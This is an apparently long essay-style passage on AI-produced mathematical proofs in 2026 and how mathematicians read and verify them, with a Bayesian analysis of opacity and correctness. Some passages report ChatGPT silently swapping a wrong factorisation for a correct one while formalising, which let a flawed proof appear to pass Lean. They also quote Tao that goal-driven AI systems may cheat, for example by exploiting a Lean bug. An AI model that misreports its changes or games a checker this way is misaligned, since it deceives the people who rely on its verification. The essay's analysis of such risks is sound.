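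The 0.68 figure also comes from three runs of one model on identical instructions, so one would expect them to agree. Li and colleagues report that different models also overlap more with one another than with Heath, but the models were not very similar in other ways. Fable took a different route from Heath in 34 of the 465 propositions, and Astra did so in 161. Fable's proofs averaged 702 words, Astra's 375 and Heath's 314.

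It is unclear how far these findings apply to research. Every proof in the *Elements* has a complete list of what it may use, and most are less than a page long. A research paper draws on thousands of results that its readers already know, so deciding which to cite is a large part of writing it. The differences may be larger in harder mathematics, since the share of Opus proofs that took a different route rose from 10% to 69% as Heath's proofs got longer. But Li and colleagues did not test whether anyone found the AI proofs harder to read.

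### The first readers of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Mathematicians had wanted to know for nearly a century whether the velocity of a smooth flow can become infinite at some point in the fluid after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Gamburd reports that about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, that a second model took another 17 hours to formalise it in 616,000 lines of Lean, and that the written version has 166 pages.

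Mathematicians recognised the general strategy within days. The European Mathematical Society said it was closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. In their work on simpler equations, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa started with a flow that stretches the fluid near one point, added a much smaller disturbance there, and repeated this infinitely many times.

A mathematician can recognise the strategy without having read the proof. Twelve days after the announcement, Gamburd could find no public statement by anyone who had read all 166 pages. The first paper about the construction, by Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol, had appeared on 17 September. They reported using Claude and ChatGPT most heavily for "deciphering the statements of the OpenAI paper". Over several sessions they extracted the main properties of the solution and compared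 them with the written text, while two colleagues, Scott Armstrong and Tuomo Kuusi, compared them with the Lean code. Constantin and his co-authors did not claim to have checked the construction.

A related proof from the same weeks shows that using AI doesn't necessarily make a proof hard to explain. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, had used AI to prove a similar breakdown for simpler fluid equations. They called their first draft the worst write-up in the history of mathematics. But Buckmaster understood the argument, and Tao recalled him explaining the main ideas in half an hour by phone. As far as anyone knew, nobody could explain OpenAI's 166 pages to readers in this way.

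### When the Lean proof is a different proof

A reader who is stuck in the written Navier–Stokes proof can't rely on the Lean version to confirm that the difficult step is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains that the Lean proof may be a different argument from the one on the page, even if the Lean theorem is the right one.

ChatGPT was given a wrong proof of the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the proof had "passed Lean" would think the original was correct.

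A model can also replace a correct argument with a different correct one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a proof that a quantity calculated from a symmetric matrix is never negative, because it is the sum of the squares of the matrix's eigenvalues. The Lean version used the fact that it is also the sum of the squares of the entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first proof computes 9 + 1 and the second 1 + 4 + 4 + 1. Both give 10, but a student would learn nothing about eigenvalues from the second.

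The same thing happened in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 is about applying an operation that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction to a function *F* that repeats in two directions. The lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of the result using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The bound in the corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. One can write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*, where a larger |*k*| means a faster oscillation. The written proof assumes that the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, so the size of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Undoing the derivative can multiply this by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies it by up to |*k*|^*m*, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. About *r* of the pairs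 lie at a distance close to *r* from the origin, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³, or 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative and gets 1/|*k*|⁴, which also gives a finite total. With one derivative fewer than in the written proof, the total would behave like the sum of 1/*r*, which grows without limit.

This mismatch is probably harmless, because the Lean proof reaches the main theorem with the weaker bound and a specialist can confirm the stronger one with the calculation above. Another mismatch, in an estimate of the effect of pressure far from the centre, is harder to assess. The written proof states the estimate in terms of one quantity, while the Lean version also involves a second and has a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues could not recover the written bound using the paper's inequality between the two quantities.

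Bastounis and colleagues say that the written proof needs refereeing like any other paper, because Lean has checked a different text. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, which no program can do for all cases. That result covers every possible text, so it is little guide to how often a model mistranslates an actual paper. AI can help to find mismatches as well as create them. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed ChatGPT to Lemma 8.6, it described the missing derivative in less than four minutes.

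Mathematicians could trust the Lean proof but could not read it. They had not checked the written proof, though they could perhaps read it. Constantin and his co-authors were sensible to compare their statements with both proofs.

### 722 papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that it described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so Gowers's observation from August was already out of date. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

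An ordinary referee spends eight to ten hours on a paper, so reading all 722 papers once would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Some would take much longer, such as a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which came about six weeks before the full proof. Its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function involved, so outsiders can easily confirm what it proves, but they would have to read the 199 pages to learn why it is true. Only ten of the results came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

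The next day, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about problems that computers can solve approximately but probably not exactly. Suppose we want to divide people into two groups to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A known method always separates at least about 87.8% of the largest possible number of pairs. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

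Moshkovitz is about as qualified as anyone to read this proof, but she told Aaronson that it was impossible to read without AI help. Many of the citations were irrelevant or confusing. The paper mentioned earlier work without explaining how one could use it despite known results that seemed to rule that out.

Moshkovitz also had trouble finding out what the central tool did. Proofs in this area usually store information in an error-correcting code, then test the encoding by checking it in a few places. A reader needs to know that a correct encoding nearly always passes the test, and that anything that often passes must resemble a correct encoding. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra for reasonable statements of these two properties, and it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper.

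The code was new to her. It was neither of the two that specialists would have expected, and she called the recursive construction "some alien craziness". Her difficulties therefore came from both the writing and the code. An editor could collect the scattered claims and remove the irrelevant citations, but specialists would still have to learn the unfamiliar code. Freedman's listeners in San Diego also thought his ideas were crazy, but they were right to keep going.

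### Badly written or unreadable?

In a blog post of 17 September, Gowers explained why he had not signed a declaration by 25 other Fields medallists criticising AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. According to Gamburd, Gowers found the machines' proofs badly written, but not the totally opaque proofs that some people had feared. He called the poor write-ups "almost certainly a temporary annoyance". M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, similarly asked why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but stay unable to explain them. Gowers was more worried that young people would stop becoming mathematicians, leaving nobody to digest the proofs.

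Gamburd accepts that Gowers may be right about the proofs so far, but expects worse ones because companies train models to produce proofs that a checker accepts, and the checker doesn't reward legibility. This plausibly explains why the writing lags behind the mathematics, but the gap need not last. Companies can also train models on readers' judgments, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to please mathematicians. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the October release, OpenAI promised to improve the citations and exposition in future papers.

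The first readers' experience mostly supports Gowers. Moshkovitz got the statements she needed by asking a model for them, and Constantin and his co-authors extracted enough from the Navier–Stokes paper in nine days to write about it. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says that most of the October papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. But his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow got a better-written version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for one, and Gasarch wonders why OpenAI had not done the same before publishing. Someone still has to make sure, however, that a rewritten proof matches the one that Lean checked.

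Anyone can ask a model for a clearer write-up without understanding the proof, so having one doesn't mean that mathematicians have digested the proof. In October, specialists in the Unique Games Conjecture had barely started to absorb the new ideas and use them in their own work. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on a different code, one she considers natural. If she is right, students may one day learn that proof instead of the one OpenAI released.

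## The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026: a machine-checked proof and a human draft

Dana Moshkovitz struggled to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but OpenAI had at least given her a paper. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consisted of computer code and a short note. Within a day, other mathematicians confirmed that the code was correct, but they did not understand the argument. A few hours after Alpöge's release, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, by Alessandro Masullo. The draft was written in ordinary mathematical prose, but nobody had established that it was correct.

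### What the hypothesis says

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, and adding up these densities gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*. For primes up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every *x* above a few thousand, the error is less than √*x* × ln *x*/(8π), which is about 550 when *x* is a million.

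Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis differently in 1859, using the zeta function. This function is the sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + …, where *s* can be a complex number. The sum has a finite value only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other value except *s* = 1. It is easy to prove that the extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and Riemann's hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2.

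Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows roughly like *x* to the power β. Zeros off the line would come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so one zero in each pair would have a real part above 1/2. When *x* is 10¹⁰⁰, a zero with real part 0.9 would give a wave on the scale of 10⁹⁰, ignoring slower-growing factors, while the zeros on the line give waves on the scale of 10⁵⁰.

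The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about a family of related functions. One of them is 1 − 1/3*ˢ* + 1/5*ˢ* − 1/7*ˢ* + …, which tracks how many primes leave remainder 1 and how many leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Alpöge's proof covers all functions of this type, called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

### Code without a paper

The release of 20 November consisted of a four-page note and an archive in 14 parts, according to the news agency IANS (2026). The archive contained 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. The work took just under six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October, with a result OpenAI announced that day, and ends on 16 November.

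Alpöge released no paper because he thought that any version he could write so quickly would be unreadable. Torres reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That figure comes from a footnote in which Alpöge said he had generated such a document for amusement, and it is not the length of the proof. The document's first theorem began by observing that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

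He was also open about how much of the proof he had yet to learn. He said he guided the work to a promising analogy, and then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one did not fully understand. The number theorist Persiflage (2026) disagrees in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. Persiflage thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. One reader of the post added that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. That comparison is a bit generous to Alpöge, because each part of the classification had an author who understood it when it appeared.

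### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and mathematicians could now apply them to a famous case.

Buzzard's first question is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematics, and answering it often takes real work. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines by Xena's count, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. In about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean file proves only one of its corollaries.

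The Riemann hypothesis is much easier, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had vetted it long before anyone had a proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it. In words, if *s* is a complex number at which the zeta function is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The formula has *n* + 1 instead of *n* because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because Lean assigns every function a value everywhere, even where the usual zeta function is infinite.

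The next check is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to comment on the proof until the company lent him a 96-core machine. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors by the afternoon of the release. Rubinstein (2026) reports the same result from the University of Waterloo's servers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of other people compiled it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities.

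Code can compile and still prove something other than what its last line appears to say, for example if it redefines a term. To rule this out, volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code, and the two statements matched. Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib was identical, byte for byte, to the official one. He and Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, both found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

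Finally, the proof could exploit a bug in Lean. The kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, and an AI system looking for any file that Lean accepts might find another. The best protection is to check the proof with other programs. Sutherland exported it as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, which could not run any hidden code, and gave it to checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. Among them, nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

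Five files exceeded one checker's limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Two older versions of the checkers could not read one of the definitions and produced no result. No checker rejected anything, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Hales's team took about 11 years, from 2003 to 2014, to reach the same point with the Kepler conjecture, but spent most of that time writing the formal proof, which Claude had already done for the Riemann hypothesis.

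The size of the archive is a poor guide to how hard the ideas are. A week earlier, theHigherGeometer (2026) had described another Lean project, which confirmed the hypothesis only for zeros with an imaginary part of at most 100 million. Nobody had doubted that result, but it took 240 million lines, about 14 times as many as Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis for all zeros.

### The idea, as far as people could tell

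Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found around 1970 for a simpler version of the problem, which involves counting the solutions of an equation in remainders. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − *x* has seven solutions if *x* and *y* are remainders on division by 5. For a prime *p* there should be about *p* solutions, and the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most a constant times √*p*. André Weil had proved this in the 1940s using advanced theory.

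Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, counting a double root twice. He built a function that vanishes *m* times at each of the *N* solutions but has at most about *mp* + *cp* zeros in total, where *c* is a constant. So *mN* is at most about *mp* + *cp*, and *N* is at most about *p* + *cp*/*m*. If *p* is about 10,000 and *c* is 2, a function that vanishes once at each solution gives a bound of about 30,000, which is useless. One that vanishes 100 times at each solution gives about 10,200. The best choice of *m* is about √*p*, which makes the error about *c*√*p*, the right size.

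A function vanishes more than once at a point if both it and its derivative are zero there. For example, (*x* − 3)² and its derivative 2(*x* − 3) are both zero at *x* = 3. The method had broken down at this step for ordinary primes, because a whole number such as 12 has no useful derivative.

Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated vanishing with a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns a function with one group of symmetries into a function with another, often larger, group. In the part of the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge explains that each lift imitates one more order of vanishing. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts. This parallels Stepanov's √*p*, and the parallel is perhaps the closest thing to an explanation that an outsider could get in November.

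Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 24 November that the outline in the note made no sense to experts. One wrote that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously. Without the Lean proof, Alpöge would have been in roughly the same position as Louis de Branges after 2004.

### The first two weeks of digestion

Rubinstein wrote the first long account for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It had 164 pages by 21 November and 265 a day later. He covers only the zeta function and tries to use the language of classical number theory. In his account, the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that he proves from published theorems.

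He reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which he proves outright, and says which inputs come from the Lean development. He also works through the simplest case in full. The draft is useful because it shows a number theorist where the difficulty lies and lets different people work on different hypotheses. But someone who reads all 265 pages will not have read a proof. They also have to be careful when using the Lean code to fill the gaps, because a hypothesis in ordinary language may differ slightly from the Lean theorem that seems to correspond to it, as happened with Lemma 8.6 in the Navier–Stokes paper.

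On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The compact edition has about 76,000, making it more than 220 times shorter than the original. Removing comments and blank lines can't account for most of that reduction, since doing so shortened the project on zeros up to 10⁸ by less than a factor of four. Rubinstein calls the new version a rewriting of the original development. Because rewriting can introduce mistakes, he ran the checks again, and all six kernels accepted the compact edition on 26 November. The statements of the theorems had not changed.

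Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, probably at once. The code shrank within five days, but it is much less clear whether the ideas became any simpler. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, presumably because a person needs more explanation than a proof-checking kernel does. At 50 lines to a page, the readable edition would still fill about 6,000 pages, roughly half the length of the classification of finite simple groups.

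Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of the Cambridge mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The turnout shows how much people wanted an explanation, but Thurston's description of colloquium audiences is a reminder that they may not have been able to give one themselves afterwards. Of the five stages in Tao's account, the proof had passed through verification in a day, but exposition was only starting in early December.

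### Were number theorists shut out too?

For the first few days, number theorists could follow the proof little better than anyone else, even if they had worked on the zeta function for 30 years. The code was too long to read and Claude had not written it for people, while the note was too brief to reconstruct an argument from. Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November and, Torres reports, considered this one the least digested. The other two, about fluids, came with something a person could read.

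These obstacles then started to get smaller. Sernau's version is shorter, Rubinstein's guide is in ordinary mathematical prose, and Claude can answer questions about its own code. The remaining obstacle is the oldest one, that few readers have all the prerequisites. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted by Torres, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands programme and of arithmetic geometry. Traditionally, the people who worked on the Riemann hypothesis were those who estimate how the primes are distributed, and many of them know little about either subject. Even Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, one of the main subjects in the proof.

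*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, tries to measure this breadth by comparing five proofs that exist in Lean. Two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, came from AI. The other three are Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem about Fourier series, and a 2023 result by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao.

With Claude's help, Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it. He measured each proof's breadth as an effective number of fields. A proof spread evenly over four fields scores 4, while one that touches four fields but has nearly all its steps in one scores close to 1. The Riemann proof scored 12, the highest of the five. It also had the highest share of links between fields,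 with 29% of the links from one step to another joining different fields.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician, that he generated everything automatically, and that he assigned the steps of the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs more roughly than those of the others. The 35 fields are clusters of papers, so several of the 12 might be neighbours that one number theorist knows well. A Lean project also has to build whatever Mathlib lacks, so a proof may look broader if it relies on subjects missing from Mathlib. And two AI proofs and three human ones are too few to show much about AI proofs in general.

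Still, his result agrees with what Tao and Nuccio said after looking at the proof. If 29% is roughly right, a specialist in one field who follows the argument will keep reaching steps that depend on another. A team can divide up such a proof, as group theorists did with the classification, but it will need people who can follow the argument from one field into another.

Zador also compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching huge numbers of moves. I would not take this comparison far, for a good reason given in the note.

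 Alpöge began with Stepanov's argument and looked for a setting where it might carry over, which is how number theorists have often worked.

### Masullo's 940 pages

Ravi Vakil, a Stanford geometer and the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's draft on his teaching blog just before chairing a meeting that would last for hours. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) calls it a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that is "all human, with no AI". Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, had been studying the draft closely for months and had given extensive feedback. Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, show it to enough experts, and only then announce it.

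The draft, *The Music of the Primes*, took 12 years of work. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese technology report, outlines the argument, which starts from a formula of Weil's with the primes on one side and the zeros on the other. In 1998 the French mathematician Alain Connes obtained a related result in the form of a trace formula. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the diagonal entries add up to 1 + 1 = 2 and the eigenvalues to 3 − 1 = 2. Connes did something similar with infinite matrices, but could include only finitely many primes at a time.

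Masullo wants to include all the primes. He splits the problem up prime by prime and argues that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing to the trace. That leaves the case Connes had already calculated.

The most unusual step comes at the end and depends on how "close" is defined for two functions. Under the usual definitions, close functions have nearly equal values at every zero of the zeta function. Masullo chooses a coarser definition, under which close functions can still have very different values at points outside a narrow vertical strip around the line with real part 1/2. He argues that zeros outside the strip therefore cannot appear in the formula. Since the strip can be as narrow as one likes, only zeros on the line remain.

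An expert would probably want to check this step closely. Changing the definition of closeness cannot move a zero, so Masullo has to show that the formula still holds under the new definition and accounts for every zero. But a reader can at least find the step and ask about it, which nobody could do with Alpöge's archive on the day it appeared.

### AI models as readers

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of different AI models. A referee ordinarily spends about eight hours on one paper of normal length. To read 940 pages in that time, a person would have to read about two pages a minute.

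It may be unfair to Conrad to conclude that the models saw in an afternoon what he had missed in months. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Masullo says in the manuscript that it contains all the core ideas and many mature sections, but that he and Conrad know of scattered gaps. The models may have found some of the same gaps. A model may also be no better than a referee at telling a mistake from a step that the author left out.

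Persiflage received several of these AI reports and did not take them at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. He doubted the proof instead because he had heard about earlier ambitious claims by Masullo, though he stressed that this was second-hand and that he had never met Masullo. Heegner's case shows how badly this kind of evidence can mislead, though most mathematicians use it to decide what to read.

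An AI report is most useful when it gives a person something to check quickly. A person could quickly check the mistake that Axiom's agents found in Walter's 1986 argument, because his claim was false for a specific group. A bare report that a lemma looks unjustified leaves most of the work to the author and the referee. If models produce hundreds of such reports, an author could spend months answering them. Even so, a specialist deciding whether to spend a year on 940 pages would be foolish not to ask a model first where to look.

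Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof, IANS reports. Conrad told *Scientific American* that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision", as quoted in Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Masullo had hoped for another year to deal with the gaps. He still has reasons to finish, since his draft covers a somewhat wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof, and a correct proof by a different route would be valuable even for the zeta function alone.

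## What a proof's opacity says about its correctness and importance

At the end of November 2026, nearly all mathematicians believed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that very few of them could follow. They also had Masullo's draft, which number theorists could read but which still had gaps. In *Proofs for a Price*, De Toffoli (2024) had warned that proofs do not "wear their correctness on their sleeve" and that people make mistakes when they check them. A reader who cannot follow a proof still has to decide how far to believe it. Failing to follow it is some evidence against it, but the strength of that evidence depends on who the reader is and how hard they have tried.

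### Opacity as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise. It uses odds, the chance that the proof is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong, so odds of 4 mean an 80% chance that the proof is correct.

posterior odds = prior odds × P(opaque if correct) ÷ P(opaque if wrong)

The prior odds are the odds that a proof is correct before we consider its opacity. The two probabilities are how often correct proofs and wrong proofs are opaque to a particular group of readers. If they are equal, opacity is not evidence for or against correctness.

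A mathematician who cannot follow a proof from another subfield has learned almost nothing about whether it is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof is equally likely to be correct or wrong, and that outsiders cannot follow 95% of correct proofs and 90% of wrong ones. If outsiders cannot follow this proof, the odds that it is correct become 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 50% to about 51%.

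Suppose that specialists have worked on the proof for a long time and still cannot follow it. This happens with 5% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones. Starting again from even odds, the odds that the proof is correct become 0.05/0.60, or 1/12, which is a chance of about 8%. We should not also multiply by the outsiders' 1.06, because outsiders will not be able to follow a proof that specialists cannot.

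Finally, a formal version of the proof passes a machine check, which 99% of correct proofs and 0.1% of wrong ones would pass. This multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 990, from 1/12 to 82.5, and raises the probability to about 99%.

The last step assumes that opaque wrong proofs are no more likely to pass the check than clear wrong ones, and likewise for correct proofs. That may be false for AI proofs. Tao says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it, and a system that found a bug in Lean might well produce a long, strange file. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) cites Leo de Moura's August postmortem on one such bug. If 2% of opaque wrong proofs passed, the final chance in the example would be 80%.

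A starting chance of 50% is also far too high for a famous problem. If only one claimed proof in a hundred is right, the same two pieces of evidence bring the chance to only 45%. To get back to 99%, the check would have to let through no more than about one in 100,000 wrong proofs. It seems reasonable to think the Riemann proof met that standard, because several independently written checkers accepted it and experts had vetted the statement in advance. An announcement that a file "compiles in Lean" deserves much less confidence.

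### The earlier cases

The rule gives sensible answers for most of the earlier cases if we ask who could not follow the proof and how long they had tried:

- Ruffini's contemporaries mostly never tried to read his proof, so their silence was hardly evidence against it.
- Kempe's readers followed his proof easily, which was only weak evidence for it, because wrong proofs can be clear too.
- Galois's referees made a serious effort and failed, so the rule would have counted against a memoir that was essentially right.
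- Heegner's readers doubted his proof without knowing the old textbook behind it, which made them outsiders for this purpose.
- Mochizuki's critics got stuck on one step after long study, and this is strong evidence against his proof as written.
- Alpöge's proof was only days old, so its opacity meant little either way, and the machine check decided the matter.

We cannot use these cases to replace the invented probabilities with real ones. People remember Galois and Heegner because they turned out to be right. The historical record leaves out equally obscure manuscripts that were wrong, as well as correct proofs that nobody managed to read.

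A reliable estimate of how a proof's opacity relates to its correctness would need a sample of claimed proofs chosen before anyone knew whether they were correct. Specialists would have to record how hard they found each one, then wait to learn which were wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, know of no central, widely credited result whose error took more than a century of active research to find, but they add that mathematicians may lose interest in a subject and never discover that one of its results is wrong. First Proof's October round, which scored correctness and exposition separately, was a start, but it had only ten problems.

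### Ten minutes with a claimed breakthrough

Experts rarely have months to find out whether they can follow a proof, so they judge it by quicker signs. In January 2008, several people asked Scott Aaronson about a preprint that claimed to give a fast way to tell whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, a famous problem in computer science. He had not read it, and said that reading all such papers would leave him no time for anything else. Three of his blog's readers thought the paper looked good, but the author withdrew the claim.

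Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* lists signs for deciding in ten minutes or less whether a paper claiming a breakthrough is worth reading. The most reliable signs are about the mathematics. One is that the approach conflicts with a known impossibility result. Another is that the approach would prove something much stronger than the author claims, perhaps something false.

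For example, take 50 switches and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". A paper claims that no fast method can always tell whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. It argues that there are 2⁵⁰ settings, about a million billion, and that ruling out each one takes time. One of Aaronson's readers, who had reviewed such papers, said many of them come down to this argument. But the same argument would apply if each condition involved only two switches, and computer scientists have long had a fast method for that case. So a reader can know the argument is wrong without finding the faulty line.

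Other signs are in the writing. The author may not use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, may spend pages on textbook definitions, or may praise the result's "deep philosophical implications". The claim may also weaken from "we show" at the start of the paper to "seems to work" at the end.

One of Aaronson's signs that a proof is wrong is that its techniques seem too weak for the problem. He found this sign the hardest to apply, but often decisive. He compares it to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing. Even if you see Chinese signs, you are probably in Chinatown, because Beijing is too far away to reach in that time.

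Experts can disagree about whether a paper shows these signs. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists proved that a computer can always determine quickly whether a number is prime. One reader thought their paper failed three of Aaronson's tests, including the one about weak techniques. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in the paper and a reason nobody had tried it earlier. He also said a paper can fail some tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

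Mathematicians were still recommending such tests three years later, when *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) discussed them after two more claims had run into trouble. One was Gerhard Opfer's claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

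### Signs that a method works

Aaronson was mostly looking for reasons to stop reading. In a December 2017 comment on the abc dispute, Tao described a reason to continue, an early "proof of concept" in which the new method gives an interesting result in an existing subject. 知社's *陶哲轩点评望月新一、张益唐和佩雷尔曼* reprints the comment in full.

By the seventh page of his first paper, Perelman had shown that Ricci flow has no "breathers", spaces that change shape under the flow and later return to their starting shape. He had found a quantity that keeps rising as long as the shape changes, so the space can never return to the shape it started with. This result was far from the Poincaré conjecture, but it was new, and Tao thinks it helped to convince experts that the papers contained good ideas. Zhang's key reduction came about six pages after his routine lemmas. In Mochizuki's work, as far as Tao could tell,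 the shortest demonstration that the ideas could produce something new was the argument of more than 300 pages for the abc conjecture itself.

Tao also said that in failed attacks on problems like the Riemann hypothesis, the author usually transforms the problem into one that looks harder and harder, until a mistaken step makes it "miraculously" easy. Zhang's reduction instead made the problem look more manageable.

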